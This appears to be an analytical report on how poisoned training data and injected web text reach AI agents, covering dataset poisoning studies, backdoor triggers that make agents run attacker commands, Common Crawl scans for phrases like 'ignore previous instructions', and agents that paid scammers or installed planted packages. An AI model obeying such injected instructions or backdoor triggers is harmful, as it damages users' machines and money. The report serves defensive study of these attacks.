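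However, one page among billions in the training data usually has far less influence on an answer than a passage the model is reading as it answers. Training data is most dangerous when it contains a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave unusually only when a particular *trigger* appears in its input. Ordinary tests may miss the problem because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A backdoor can also connect the two kinds of contamination, because the trigger may be on a web page that the agent reads long after training.

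### Why a snapshot outlasts a repair

Common Crawl never changes its raw files after writing them, so if it copies a page that a vandal has added a sentence to, that crawl keeps the sentence even after the page is repaired. A search index drops the sentence when it next copies the repaired page.

Brief contamination rarely coincides with a crawler's visit. If a page is contaminated for six hours and a crawler copies it once every 30 days (720 hours) at a random time, the chance of copying the bad version is 6/720, or about 0.8%. If an agent's search index then uses that copy until the next visit, the agent gets the bad text for 720 hours. Over many such episodes, the average exposure is still six hours (6/720 of 720 hours), the same as for an agent that reads the live page, but it is concentrated in a few 720-hour periods.

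If developers kept using a dataset for five years without replacing its copy of the page, the average time it served the bad version would rise to 360 hours per episode, 60 times as long as the live page did. C4 comes from a single crawl, so later crawls don't correct it.

Derived datasets create more copies of a page. Deleting a bad page from the original dataset doesn't remove it from copies that others have already downloaded or filtered. Filters offer only partial protection, because different projects use similar ones. If ten filtered datasets each had an independent 5% chance of keeping a page, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one kept it. Similar filters make it more likely that either none of the datasets keep the page or several do.

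### Expired domains and predictable dumps

The random timing in the example no longer applies if an attacker knows when the copying will happen. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in Wikipedia dumps and a different weakness in image datasets.

To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, the maintainers of many image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If the registration of a domain on the list has lapsed, whoever buys the domain controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 images.

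To test the effect of such a purchase, the researchers replaced images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. With 1,000 replaced images per target, or 0.00025% of the data, the model gave the chosen wrong label to six of ten target images. They also bought some expired domains and logged requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have contaminated, but found no evidence that anyone had done so.

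Smaller datasets inherited the weakness because people usually took subsets of the datasets with billions of images instead of downloading them in full. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, takes almost all its images from one of these larger datasets.

The proposed defence was a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular download program gained an option to check hashes.

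Checking each image against a stored hash stops a later owner of the domain from substituting a different image, but it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Checking would have discarded 62% of the available images. The makers of LAION-400M made the check optional, and three datasets that appeared after the study's first release had no hashes.

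Hashes would be less useful for text from Common Crawl, because users get the text from its archive instead of fetching the pages again. Hashes also can't show whether a page was contaminated when the crawler first copied it.

Wikipedia's dumps followed a predictable schedule, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate when a dump would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before then could enter the dump even if volunteers soon reversed it. Without editing any articles themselves, the researchers combined their timing estimates with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverse changes, and concluded that an attacker could have contaminated 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a dump.

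Reaching 6.5% would require somebody to edit every article, which account bans and limits on editing speed would prevent. The figure is more useful as a cautious estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in a dump. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours, and dumps are about 15 days apart, so an edit made at a random time would have about a 0.7% chance. Good timing raises that chance at least ninefold. In the 35 other languages they examined, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 editions were easier to contaminate than the English one.

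The researchers suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. They calculated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from an edit of average duration, leaving 10.5% unprotected. The study doesn't establish how much random order would help, because the 10.5% isn't comparable with the 6.5% they estimated would be unprotected with no defence. They chose cautious assumptions for the 6.5%, but reached the 10.5% by simply dividing the average duration of 2.5 hours by 24.

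The evidence for delaying the dump is stronger. Editors reverse about 50% of the bad edits they eventually catch within five minutes, and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held each dump for a day and applied corrections from trusted editors, the dump would contain about a fifth as many of these edits. But the delay wouldn't remove bad edits that editors catch later or never catch, which are probably more common on obscure articles. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that Wikipedia adopted either measure.

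### How many documents a backdoor needs

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Earlier studies had usually described contaminated training data as a percentage, which implied that larger models should be safer because developers train them on more data and an attacker would need more documents to reach the same share. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

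They mixed 100, 250 or 500 contaminated documents into the training data to try to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by comparing the *perplexity* of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

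The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it took no more contaminated documents to affect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. For this behaviour, an estimate based on a fixed percentage of the training data would have greatly overstated the amount of text needed to contaminate a large model.

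The 250-document result covers only a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and the researchers leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed them. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and none of the 72 models went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German weakened as the researchers continued training the model on clean text.

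The figure of 250 documents also doesn't apply to false claims. An artificial trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the data, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it from other text. A false claim about a well-known company would appear alongside many pages that contradict it, so 250 documents would probably have less influence. They might have more influence on an obscure subject.

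### What filters and deduplication remove

Souly and colleagues did not measure how often a comment posted on somebody else's web page would end up in a training dataset, so Graf and colleagues estimated it. To avoid contaminating real sites, Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages that Common Crawl had already collected, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through filters from Dolma 3.

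| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

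The filters removed about 94% of the pages with a surviving planted comment, but not because they detected the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed at about the same rate (7.2%, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments), and the researchers found no significant effect from replacing the comments. The filters mostly evaluate the whole page, and a comment of about 38 words is a small part of it.

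Deduplication made no difference in this test. The version used compares whole documents, so it treats two articles as different even if the same comment appears under both. A method that looks for repeated passages within pages might catch identical comments, but an attacker could vary the wording.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a separate test, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. This is to be expected, since a good paraphrase cleans up strange text and keeps the meaning of normal sentences.

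Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The comparison is a misleading measure of what one attacker could do, because reaching 0.13% would require a successful comment on every page that has a comment section, or about 68 million comments in a crawl of two billion pages. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of unfiltered pages and the other is a share of a filtered dataset.

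They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 contaminated documents into a dataset. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. This assumes that no moderator removes the comments and that the next crawl fetches the same pages. The figure of 250 comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens each. 250 comments of 38 words would contain only about 3% as much text, and nobody has shown that they could create a backdoor.

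### Whether later training removes the effect

After learning from web text, a model normally goes through *post-training*. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, then often on pairs of answers with the better one marked. They usually choose this data more carefully than web text, so training on it might remove what the model learned from contaminated pages.

Graf and colleagues tested this with text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which this text made up 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens. The models came to favour the same company. Training on clean examples then reduced the bias to about 40% of its original strength in the smallest model and less than 15% in the 709-million-parameter model.

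*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for a more harmful behaviour. The researchers trained models that operate a computer by typing commands and tried to make them run an attacker's command after a trigger. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was a company's name in an ordinary file path, which could appear without further action by the attacker. Contaminated text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all post-training data was clean.

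| Model size (parameters) | Rare string in text the agent reads | Company name in a file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These are the shares of prompts where the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate per attempt is lower. Models trained without the contaminated text never issued it.

The rare string matters more for popular web pages than the file-path result, though the file-path result is more alarming. If many agents used a model with this backdoor, a trigger on one widely read page could affect all of them, although at 10.5% in 32 attempts most exposures would have no effect. The contaminated text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The 4-billion-parameter model still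 sometimes issued the command when the share was only 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues added the text after the dataset had been filtered, so they didn't test how much of it would have passed the filters.

The two studies don't settle whether larger models retain more contamination. Their model sizes barely overlap, and they test very different behaviors. One tests a mild preference between companies, and the other tests a command tied to a trigger. Ordinary post-training may dilute a general preference but leave the backdoor intact, because the training examples may never include the trigger.

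The subject of the post-training data may matter for the same reason. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Contaminating 2% of 4,500 refusal examples in the first stage of post-training was enough to plant it, but clean training on preferred answers then deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same collection, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and their file-path backdoor hardly changed, going from 92.0% to 91.3% in the largest model. The collection teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with which commands to type into a computer.

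## How often popular pages are contaminated, and for how long

A popular page does harm only if someone contaminates it, the bad text stays up while agents visit, and some of those agents act on it. Scans of the live web give rough figures for all three. These scans mostly cover injected instructions, because software can search for their typical phrases much more easily than it can recognize a false claim.

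### What the scans found

The most detailed results come from Khodayari and colleagues, who processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". Many of the 31,206 matches came from tutorials or news articles about the technique, so two reviewers checked the matches, grouping near-identical ones. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

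Most of the affected hosts in these totals came from Shodan and Censys, which index machines connected to the internet and which the researchers searched directly for the suspicious phrases. Dividing the totals by the 1.2 billion pages in the crawl would therefore give the wrong rate. The crawl contained 9,676 affected pages on 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. An agent that read 20 random pages per task would open an affected page about once in 6,200 tasks.

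The number of people behind the injections is probably much smaller than the number of pages. Affected hosts in the crawl had an average of 42 injections each, and 54 templates account for 95% of all injections. One template, an instruction for a model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Almost the same number of hosts send a custom header named X-LLM, so most of these hosts probably share one configuration.

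Most of the injections wouldn't do much damage. In 8,894 cases the text is meant to disrupt the model, usually by asking for random or repetitive output. In 4,093 it objects to the reuse of personal data or copyrighted work, in 3,096 it is meant to expose bots, in 1,521 it promotes a product, a page or a job candidate, and in only 13 it is meant to steal data. One injection can belong to several groups.

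A keyword search can't find plain false claims. The invented restaurant recommendation that misled research agents in the Reddit simulation contained none of the 3,963 phrases, and a wrong dose or a changed phone number wouldn't contain any either. Khodayari and colleagues also expect that they missed disguised wording and injections in other languages, so they describe their count as a lower bound. The total amount of contamination, including false claims, could be many times higher, but this scan can't be used to estimate it.

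Google searched several monthly Common Crawl archives in a similar way. It used software to find known phrases and a Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place on its page, then had people review the results. The number of malicious cases, meaning attempts to steal data or destroy files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts. If they were small, such as a rise from 25 cases to 33, the increase could easily be due to chance. Google rated the attempts as unsophisticated and thought most came from individual site owners running experiments or pranks.

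The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week of April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint found pages with complete payment instructions for agents that can spend money. Neither company found a coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organized tools.

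A scan from October 2026 covered only HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before the page itself. Browsers don't display them, but some agents' tools pass them to the model. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. She did the work for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents, and found 7,959 sites with headers written for AI systems. Most just point to another resource, usually *llms.txt*, a file in which a site describes itself for AI systems. Only 30 sites sent injections, and 22 of those sent pranks.

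Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files. Ten matched the patterns for the most severe kind of injection, but the researchers read all ten and found only four to be genuine injections.

| Scan | Material searched | Confirmed injections |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion pages, October 2025 | 9,676 pages on 285 hosts |
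| Google | 2 to 3 billion pages a month | Not published |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files, July 2026 | 4 files |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses, September 2026 | 30 sites |

These results can't show a trend, because each scan searched different material with different phrases. Openly worded injections were rare on crawled pages in all four scans, though the scans mostly didn't cover social media sites.

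A site may also serve crawlers and agents different versions of a page. In Andrews's data, 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. IlSoftware.it describes a demonstration by Signals Corps in which a server recognized an agent and added an instruction to download and run a script, while the page itself stayed the same. An attacker who targets one company's agents this way could escape every scan in the table.

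### Contamination by site rank

Khodayari and colleagues looked up affected domains in the Tranco ranking to compare popular and obscure sites. Injection rates were lower for the top 10,000 sites, regardless of subject, and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Most affected domains ranked between 100,000 and 1 million.

That last fact is weak evidence, because this range contains 90% of a list of a million sites, so about nine in ten affected domains would be there even if popularity made no difference. The rates are more informative, and may even understate the difference between individual pages. Common Crawl samples more pages from well-connected domains, so it is more likely to find at least one bad page on each.

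Some subjects don't fit the pattern. Contamination rates were elevated for job boards, web hosts, shops and phone companies, even in the top 1,000 or between ranks 10,000 and 50,000, but low for banks and airlines. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that people with something to gain target commercial sites. Another possible explanation is that job boards, shops and web hosts publish text by outsiders, whereas banks and airlines write nearly all of their own. These exceptions may depend on very few sites, because the roughly 2,000 affected hosts were divided among many subjects and rank bands.

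Popular sites may have fewer injections mainly because their owners don't choose to add them, rather than because their security is better. Site operators themselves placed 79.9% of the injections, on 92.2% of affected hosts, and security measures don't stop owners from writing what they like on their own pages. Owners of large sites may hold back perhaps because a prank could drive readers away or because many staff review each change.

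The scan therefore provides little evidence of how often outsiders contaminate a popular site. Only 1.4% of the injections were in visitors' comments and posts. This share probably understates what visitors add, since moderators delete many bad comments before a crawler arrives, and someone who wants to promote a supplement is more likely to post a fake testimonial than an order to ignore instructions.

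### How bad text gets onto well-defended sites

A company can protect its own servers and still publish text it doesn't control, most obviously through contributions from outsiders. Job advertisements and similar material from outside contributors, not counting comments, accounted for 20.1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. (The shares they report add up to slightly more than 100%.) One host had 2,180 injections, and they attribute such clusters to large platforms that repeat the same kind of content on many pages.

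Site owners also rely on scripts, plugins and templates from other companies. More than 100,000 sites were loading a script from polyfill.io when it turned malicious in June 2024, according to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026). The script ran in visitors' browsers, so an agent that reads only text might not have been affected. But an update can also publish text meant for agents. In December 2025, an update to the content-management system behind Google's developer documentation briefly added an llms.txt file to the site. The file was harmless, but it appeared on a very well-defended site without anyone deciding to publish it.

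Templates produced 68% of the llms.txt files in Common Crawl's data, and the website builder Wix alone produced 41%. The two most common Wix templates account for about 178,000 files. A bad line in either could appear on tens of thousands of unrelated sites at once, without an attacker touching any of them.

Lapsed references are harder to notice because the page itself does not change. The expired domains in image datasets are one example, and the names of software packages can lapse in the same way. Readers who follow the reference are then misdirected, but the page's owner has no reason to fix it until somebody checks where it leads.

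Researchers at Pandex measured this problem in llms.txt files, which software companies often use to give agents installation instructions. They checked 8,565 files and found 237 faulty package references, about one for every 36 files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Some of the packages no longer existed, some had never existed, and others had moved or were misspelled. In at least one case, someone had already registered the faulty name and uploaded real malware.

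The Pandex team then registered some of the unclaimed names and uploaded packages that did nothing except report back when a machine ran them. The first report arrived four minutes later. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* adds that a machine at a Fortune 500 company reported within an hour, and that a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. Records showed that the coding agents Claude, Codex and Hermes had started some of the installations.

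This test was unusually effective because the agents had a reason to open these files, whereas most llms.txt files go unread. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) covers 137,000 domains that use traffic-measurement tools from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. About 28% of the domains had an llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Named AI tools made only about a fifth of the requests for the remaining files. A faulty reference on a small business's site may therefore never affect an agent, while one in the documentation for widely used software can lead to an installation within minutes.

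### How long injected instructions stay up

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to find out how long the injections had been present.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Already contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 93.1% |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 77.3% |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 65.8% |

Contamination may typically be shorter than the years it appears to last, because the researchers started from a single crawl, which overrepresents long-lasting cases. Suppose that nine out of ten episodes last one day and the tenth lasts two years. On any given day, 99% of the contaminated pages would belong to the two-year group, and the archive would show that about half of all contaminated pages had already been contaminated a year earlier, even though most episodes last only a day.

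The 65.8% figure is still useful for estimating exposure on a particular day, because an agent encounters the same mix of long and short episodes as a crawler does. It is not a reliable estimate of how long a new injection will survive. Operators placed most of these injections themselves and had no reason to remove them, and how long an owner keeps an anti-scraping notice doesn't show how quickly they would delete a stranger's spam.

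When the researchers revisited the pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, about 34% of the injections inside ordinary page elements had gone. Job listings had expired, and site owners had changed forms or removed content. Injections in page elements seem not to have lasted as long as the rest, which include many headers that a server sends automatically until someone changes its settings.

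### Does a popular page get cleaned sooner?

If repair time falls in exact proportion to readership, popularity makes no difference to the number of exposures per episode. A page with r agent reads a day that stays contaminated for c/r days, where c is a constant, receives:

**r × c/r = c reads while contaminated**

For example, a page with 20,000 reads a day gets 500 reads while contaminated if someone cleans it after 36 minutes, the same number as a page with two reads a day that stays contaminated for 250 days. If all pages followed this pattern, the total expected exposure would depend only on how often each page becomes contaminated.

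Popular and obscure pages could expose the same number of readers to bad text if readers did all the repairs. If each reader has a 1 in 500 chance of noticing the text and getting it removed, removal takes 500 reads on average, whether those reads take an hour or a year. Repair time might also fall less than proportionally as readership grows. If the text's duration is proportional to 1/r^a, where r is the rate of reads, the number of exposures is proportional to r^(1 − a). A page with 10,000 times the readership would have the same number of exposures if a = 1, 100 times as many if a = 0.5, and 10,000 times as many if a = 0, which means popularity doesn't speed up repair at all.

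Wikipedia is the best place to test this because it keeps every version of every article. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues measured damage by how many times people viewed the damaged version rather than how long it lasted. They estimated that editors repaired 42% of damaging edits within about one view. Hardly any ordinary readers had seen the damage by then, so they can't have made most of these repairs. Volunteers and programs check a list of recent changes, which covers little-read articles as well as popular ones.

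ClueBot NG, a program that automatically reverses edits that look like vandalism, stopped working for four periods in early 2011, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that the overall time to reverse edits nearly doubled while the program was down, although people eventually caught up. Readership can't explain this change, because the same articles were online with and without the program.

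These studies suggest that repair time on Wikipedia doesn't fall in proportion to readership. Fast patrols shorten it for all articles, which leaves popular ones with more exposures per episode. Carlini and colleagues used figures showing that about half of the bad edits that editors eventually catch are reversed within five minutes. These figures also describe Wikipedia as a whole, so they would have to be broken down by article views to give a value for a.

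Edits that patrols miss can also last longer than the averages suggest. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) found in *Disinformation on the Web* that editors detected most hoax Wikipedia articles quickly, but a small number survived for a long time and gathered links from other sites. A plausible falsehood is harder to notice than an insult, and may remain until somebody who knows the subject reads it. Popularity should help more with such text than with obvious vandalism, because a larger audience is more likely to include an expert.

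Both kinds of repair can go into one formula. Let A be agent reads per day, H human reads per day, h the chance that one human read leads to a repair, and p the daily rate at which patrols find the problem. The average number of exposures per episode is then:

**Exposures = A / (p + hH)**

In the following invented example, h is 1/500, patrols would need two days on average (p = 0.5), and there is one agent read for every ten human reads. For hidden text, h is zero, because people can't see it.

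| Human reads per day | Agent reads per day | Exposures, visible text | Exposures, hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 20,000 |

With visible text, exposures rise with popularity at first and then level off at 50, because readers clean the busiest pages almost immediately. With hidden text, exposures keep rising in proportion to readership, because readers can't see the text to remove it. This matters because 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people. Most were in headers, comments or data that browsers don't display, and others used tricks such as tiny letters or text in the background color.

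In the formula, agents add to A but not to H. If people send agents to a page instead of reading it themselves, more agents read the bad text and fewer people see it who might repair it. On a busy page where readers do nearly all the repairs, halving the human readership would double the time to repair. If the missing readers all used agents instead, agent reads per day in the example would also rise sixfold, so the number of agent exposures would rise twelvefold.

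### How often agents act on what they read

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had collected on 13 models. Each model had to summarize each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read every reply and found that the model had followed the injected instruction in 81 of them, or 1.6%.

| Format the model received | Followed the injection | Failed with an error |
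|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

HTML code shows when a line is hidden or is only a comment. Converting the page to plain text removes those signs, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. The researchers warn that the rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because some runs failed when the input was too long for the model. But these failures can't explain much of the gap. If the failed runs had complied as often as the successful ones, the rates would still have been only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses.

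The plain-text rate may understate compliance. Converting a page to text normally drops its headers and comments, where many injections are located. If some of the plain-text runs contained no injection, the compliance rate among runs that did contain one must have been higher.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of all runs and 8.0% of plain-text runs. Medium-sized models followed it in 0.6% of runs, large ones in 1.2%, and two closed models, including GPT-5.4, in 0.6%. The closed models pointed out the injection most often, in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six runs, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

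These rates are for crude injections, many of them written as jokes. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, which Andrews cites, used attacks designed to succeed. Those attacks worked 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% with them.

Compliance can be much higher when the bad text looks like part of the task. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, scammers pushed a fake documentation page up the search results. They claimed that a coding agent needed a $3 license key to fix an error and gave a cryptocurrency wallet for the payment. Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four of them paid. The other campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models judged the fake genuine, but neither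 did when the researchers gave them the real site for comparison.

Andrews found a similar effect with headers. Three Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code did not act on her test headers by default, but they did in seven of nine runs when the user's request said to follow the site's directions. The highest rates come from the Pandex test, in which the request was only to build something using a vendor's documentation. OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at a medium effort setting ran it 30% of the time.

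| What the agent encountered | How often it acted |
|---|---|
| Injections collected from live pages | 1.6% of runs |
| Fake documentation demanding a payment | 4 of 26 models |
| Faulty package name in official documentation | 30% to at least 90% of runs, by model |
| Test headers, after the user said to follow the site | 7 of 9 runs |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they can't be compared precisely, but the range is very wide. Developers train models to notice when an order to ignore all instructions conflicts with the user's request, but an installation line in official documentation is what the user asked the agent to find. The deep-research agents that repeated an invented name in 38% to 51% of exposed runs were also doing what users wanted. Scans for suspicious phrases therefore count overt orders, which agents follow least often, and miss the contamination they follow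 most.

This weakens the case for treating popular sites as safe. Even if crude injections are rare on top-ranked sites, those sites could still contain an outdated package name or a false statement, and an agent may have more reason to trust either on an official site than on an unknown blog.

### What remains after a page is clean

After a page is repaired, a search engine or an AI provider may keep giving agents a contaminated cached copy until the next update. OpenAI's Codex, for example, uses cached search results by default. If the timing of updates is unrelated to the contamination, caching doesn't raise average exposure, for the same reason that regularly replaced dataset snapshots don't.

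The average does rise if contamination triggers an update. For example, a search engine might copy a page soon after any change, but at most once a day. Suppose a vandal edits the page, the engine copies it five minutes later, and an editor repairs it five minutes after that. The live page was wrong for ten minutes, but agents using the cache get the bad version for 24 hours, 144 times as long. Quick repair would barely help those agents unless the site could request a new copy from the search engine.

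A shared cache also makes exposure more uniform. When agents fetch a live page at different times, a short contamination affects only some of them. If a provider instead stores one copy for all its agents, they all get the same version that day, whether clean or contaminated.

Agent memory can cause a larger increase. Some agents save notes about the user, earlier tasks or useful sources, and software adds these notes to the model's input in later sessions. If a note contains contaminated text, each later session that loads it is another exposure, even if the agent never returns to the page. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with a model that could store notes. An injected instruction made the model save a copy of the instruction, which took effect again when the model read the note in a new session.

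The number of extra exposures is:

**Exposures from memory = reads while contaminated × chance of saving the text × later sessions per day × days until deletion**

In the opening example, agents read the popular page 5,000 times during its six hours of contamination. If 1% of those reads led to a saved note, and each note entered three sessions a day for 60 days, the notes would cause 5,000 × 0.01 × 3 × 60 = 9,000 further exposures. That is nearly twice as many as the page itself caused, and almost all would occur after the page was clean.

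Faster repair still helps, because fewer agents read the bad text and save it. Cleaning the page in three hours instead of six would halve both numbers. But once an agent has saved a note, the site's editors can't reach it, and the user may not know it exists. A provider could limit the damage by recording the source of every note and deleting those from pages later found to be contaminated. Making notes expire after seven days instead of 60 would also help, reducing the 9,000 later exposures to 1,050.

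Some effects continue after the note that caused them is deleted. If an agent has installed a malicious package because of a faulty reference in documentation, correcting the reference protects the next agent, but the package stays on the first agent's machine until somebody removes it.

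## When agents write back to pages: from exposure to spread

If all the agents that read a contaminated page only report to their users, the page is a broadcast source. At a compliance rate of 0.1%, it affects 10 agents if 10,000 read it and 20 if 20,000 read it, but no other page becomes contaminated. For the contamination to spread, agents must copy the text to pages that other agents read.

Epidemiologists make the same distinction. Training material on OppiaMobile calls an epidemic *common-source* if it arises from a single source and *propagated* if the infection passes from person to person. A *mixed* epidemic starts from a common source and then spreads between people. A popular page whose readers sometimes post elsewhere would be a mixed case.

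Only spread has an *epidemic threshold*, the level of infectiousness above which an outbreak keeps growing instead of dying out. If developers make agents 20% less likely to comply, a broadcast affects 20% fewer agents. But if the text spreads and each contaminated page leads to 1.1 more, the same improvement lowers that number to 0.88, and an outbreak that would have kept growing ends after about eight pages on average.

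### Deriving the reproduction number

The *reproduction number*, R, fell from 1.1 to 0.88. R is the average number of new pages that one contaminated page contaminates through the agents that read it.

Let k_i be the number of agents that read page i while it is contaminated, which is its daily agent reads times the days until someone cleans it. If each read affects the agent with chance b (the compliance rate), the page affects b × k_i agents. If affected agents write an average of m copies of the text each, counting those that write none, the page produces m × b × k_i copies.

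What a copy does next depends on where it lands. Let w_i be the chance that a write lands on page i, so that these chances add up to 1 over all pages. A copy on page i leads to m × b × k_i further copies, and averaging over the places where it might land gives:

**R = m × b × Σ w_i × k_i**

The first copy leads to R more on average, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first copy, is 1/(1 − R), which is two copies for an R of 0.5, ten for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. If R is above 1, the number of copies grows until few clean pages are left or somebody intervenes.

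The sum takes a simple form in two cases. If agents write to all pages equally often, every w_i is 1/N, where N is the number of pages, and the sum is just the average readership:

**R = m × b × mean(k)**

If agents instead write to pages in proportion to how many agents read them, w_i is k_i divided by the total of all k, and the formula becomes:

**R = m × b × mean(k²)/mean(k)**

A page's readership enters the second formula twice. A page with 1,000 times as many readers as another is 1,000 times as likely to receive a copy, and a copy there reaches 1,000 times as many agents. A vandal who defaces whatever page he is reading follows this pattern, as would an agent that replies in threads it has just read.

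Agents' actual writes will fall between these cases or outside them. In general, the sum equals mean(k) plus N times the covariance between a page's chance of receiving a write and its readership. A similar covariance term appeared in the formula for expected reach, where it showed whether contamination favoured popular pages.

### One hub and 999 small pages

Suppose there are 1,000 pages. While contaminated, one page, the hub, has 10,000 agent readers and the other 999 have 10 each, for an average of 19.99 per page. One read in 1,000 affects the agent (b = 0.001), and each affected agent writes one copy (m = 1).

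| | Even writing | Writing in proportion to readership |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a copy lands on the hub | 0.1% | 50% |
| Part of R from the hub | 0.01 | 5.0025 |
| Part of R from the 999 small pages | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| R | 0.02 | 5.0 |

When agents write evenly across pages, a contaminated hub is still almost purely a broadcast source. It affects ten agents, who leave ten copies on pages that are hardly ever read, and those copies together affect about 0.2 more agents.

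With proportional writing, R is 250 times as high, at 5.0, but almost all of that comes from the hub. When the hub is contaminated, its readers write ten copies, of which about five land back on the hub and five on small pages. Each copy on a small page leads to only 0.01 more. The number of contaminated pages therefore doesn't grow fivefold at each step, as an R of 5.0 might suggest. The high R means that the hub may become contaminated again after someone cleans it.

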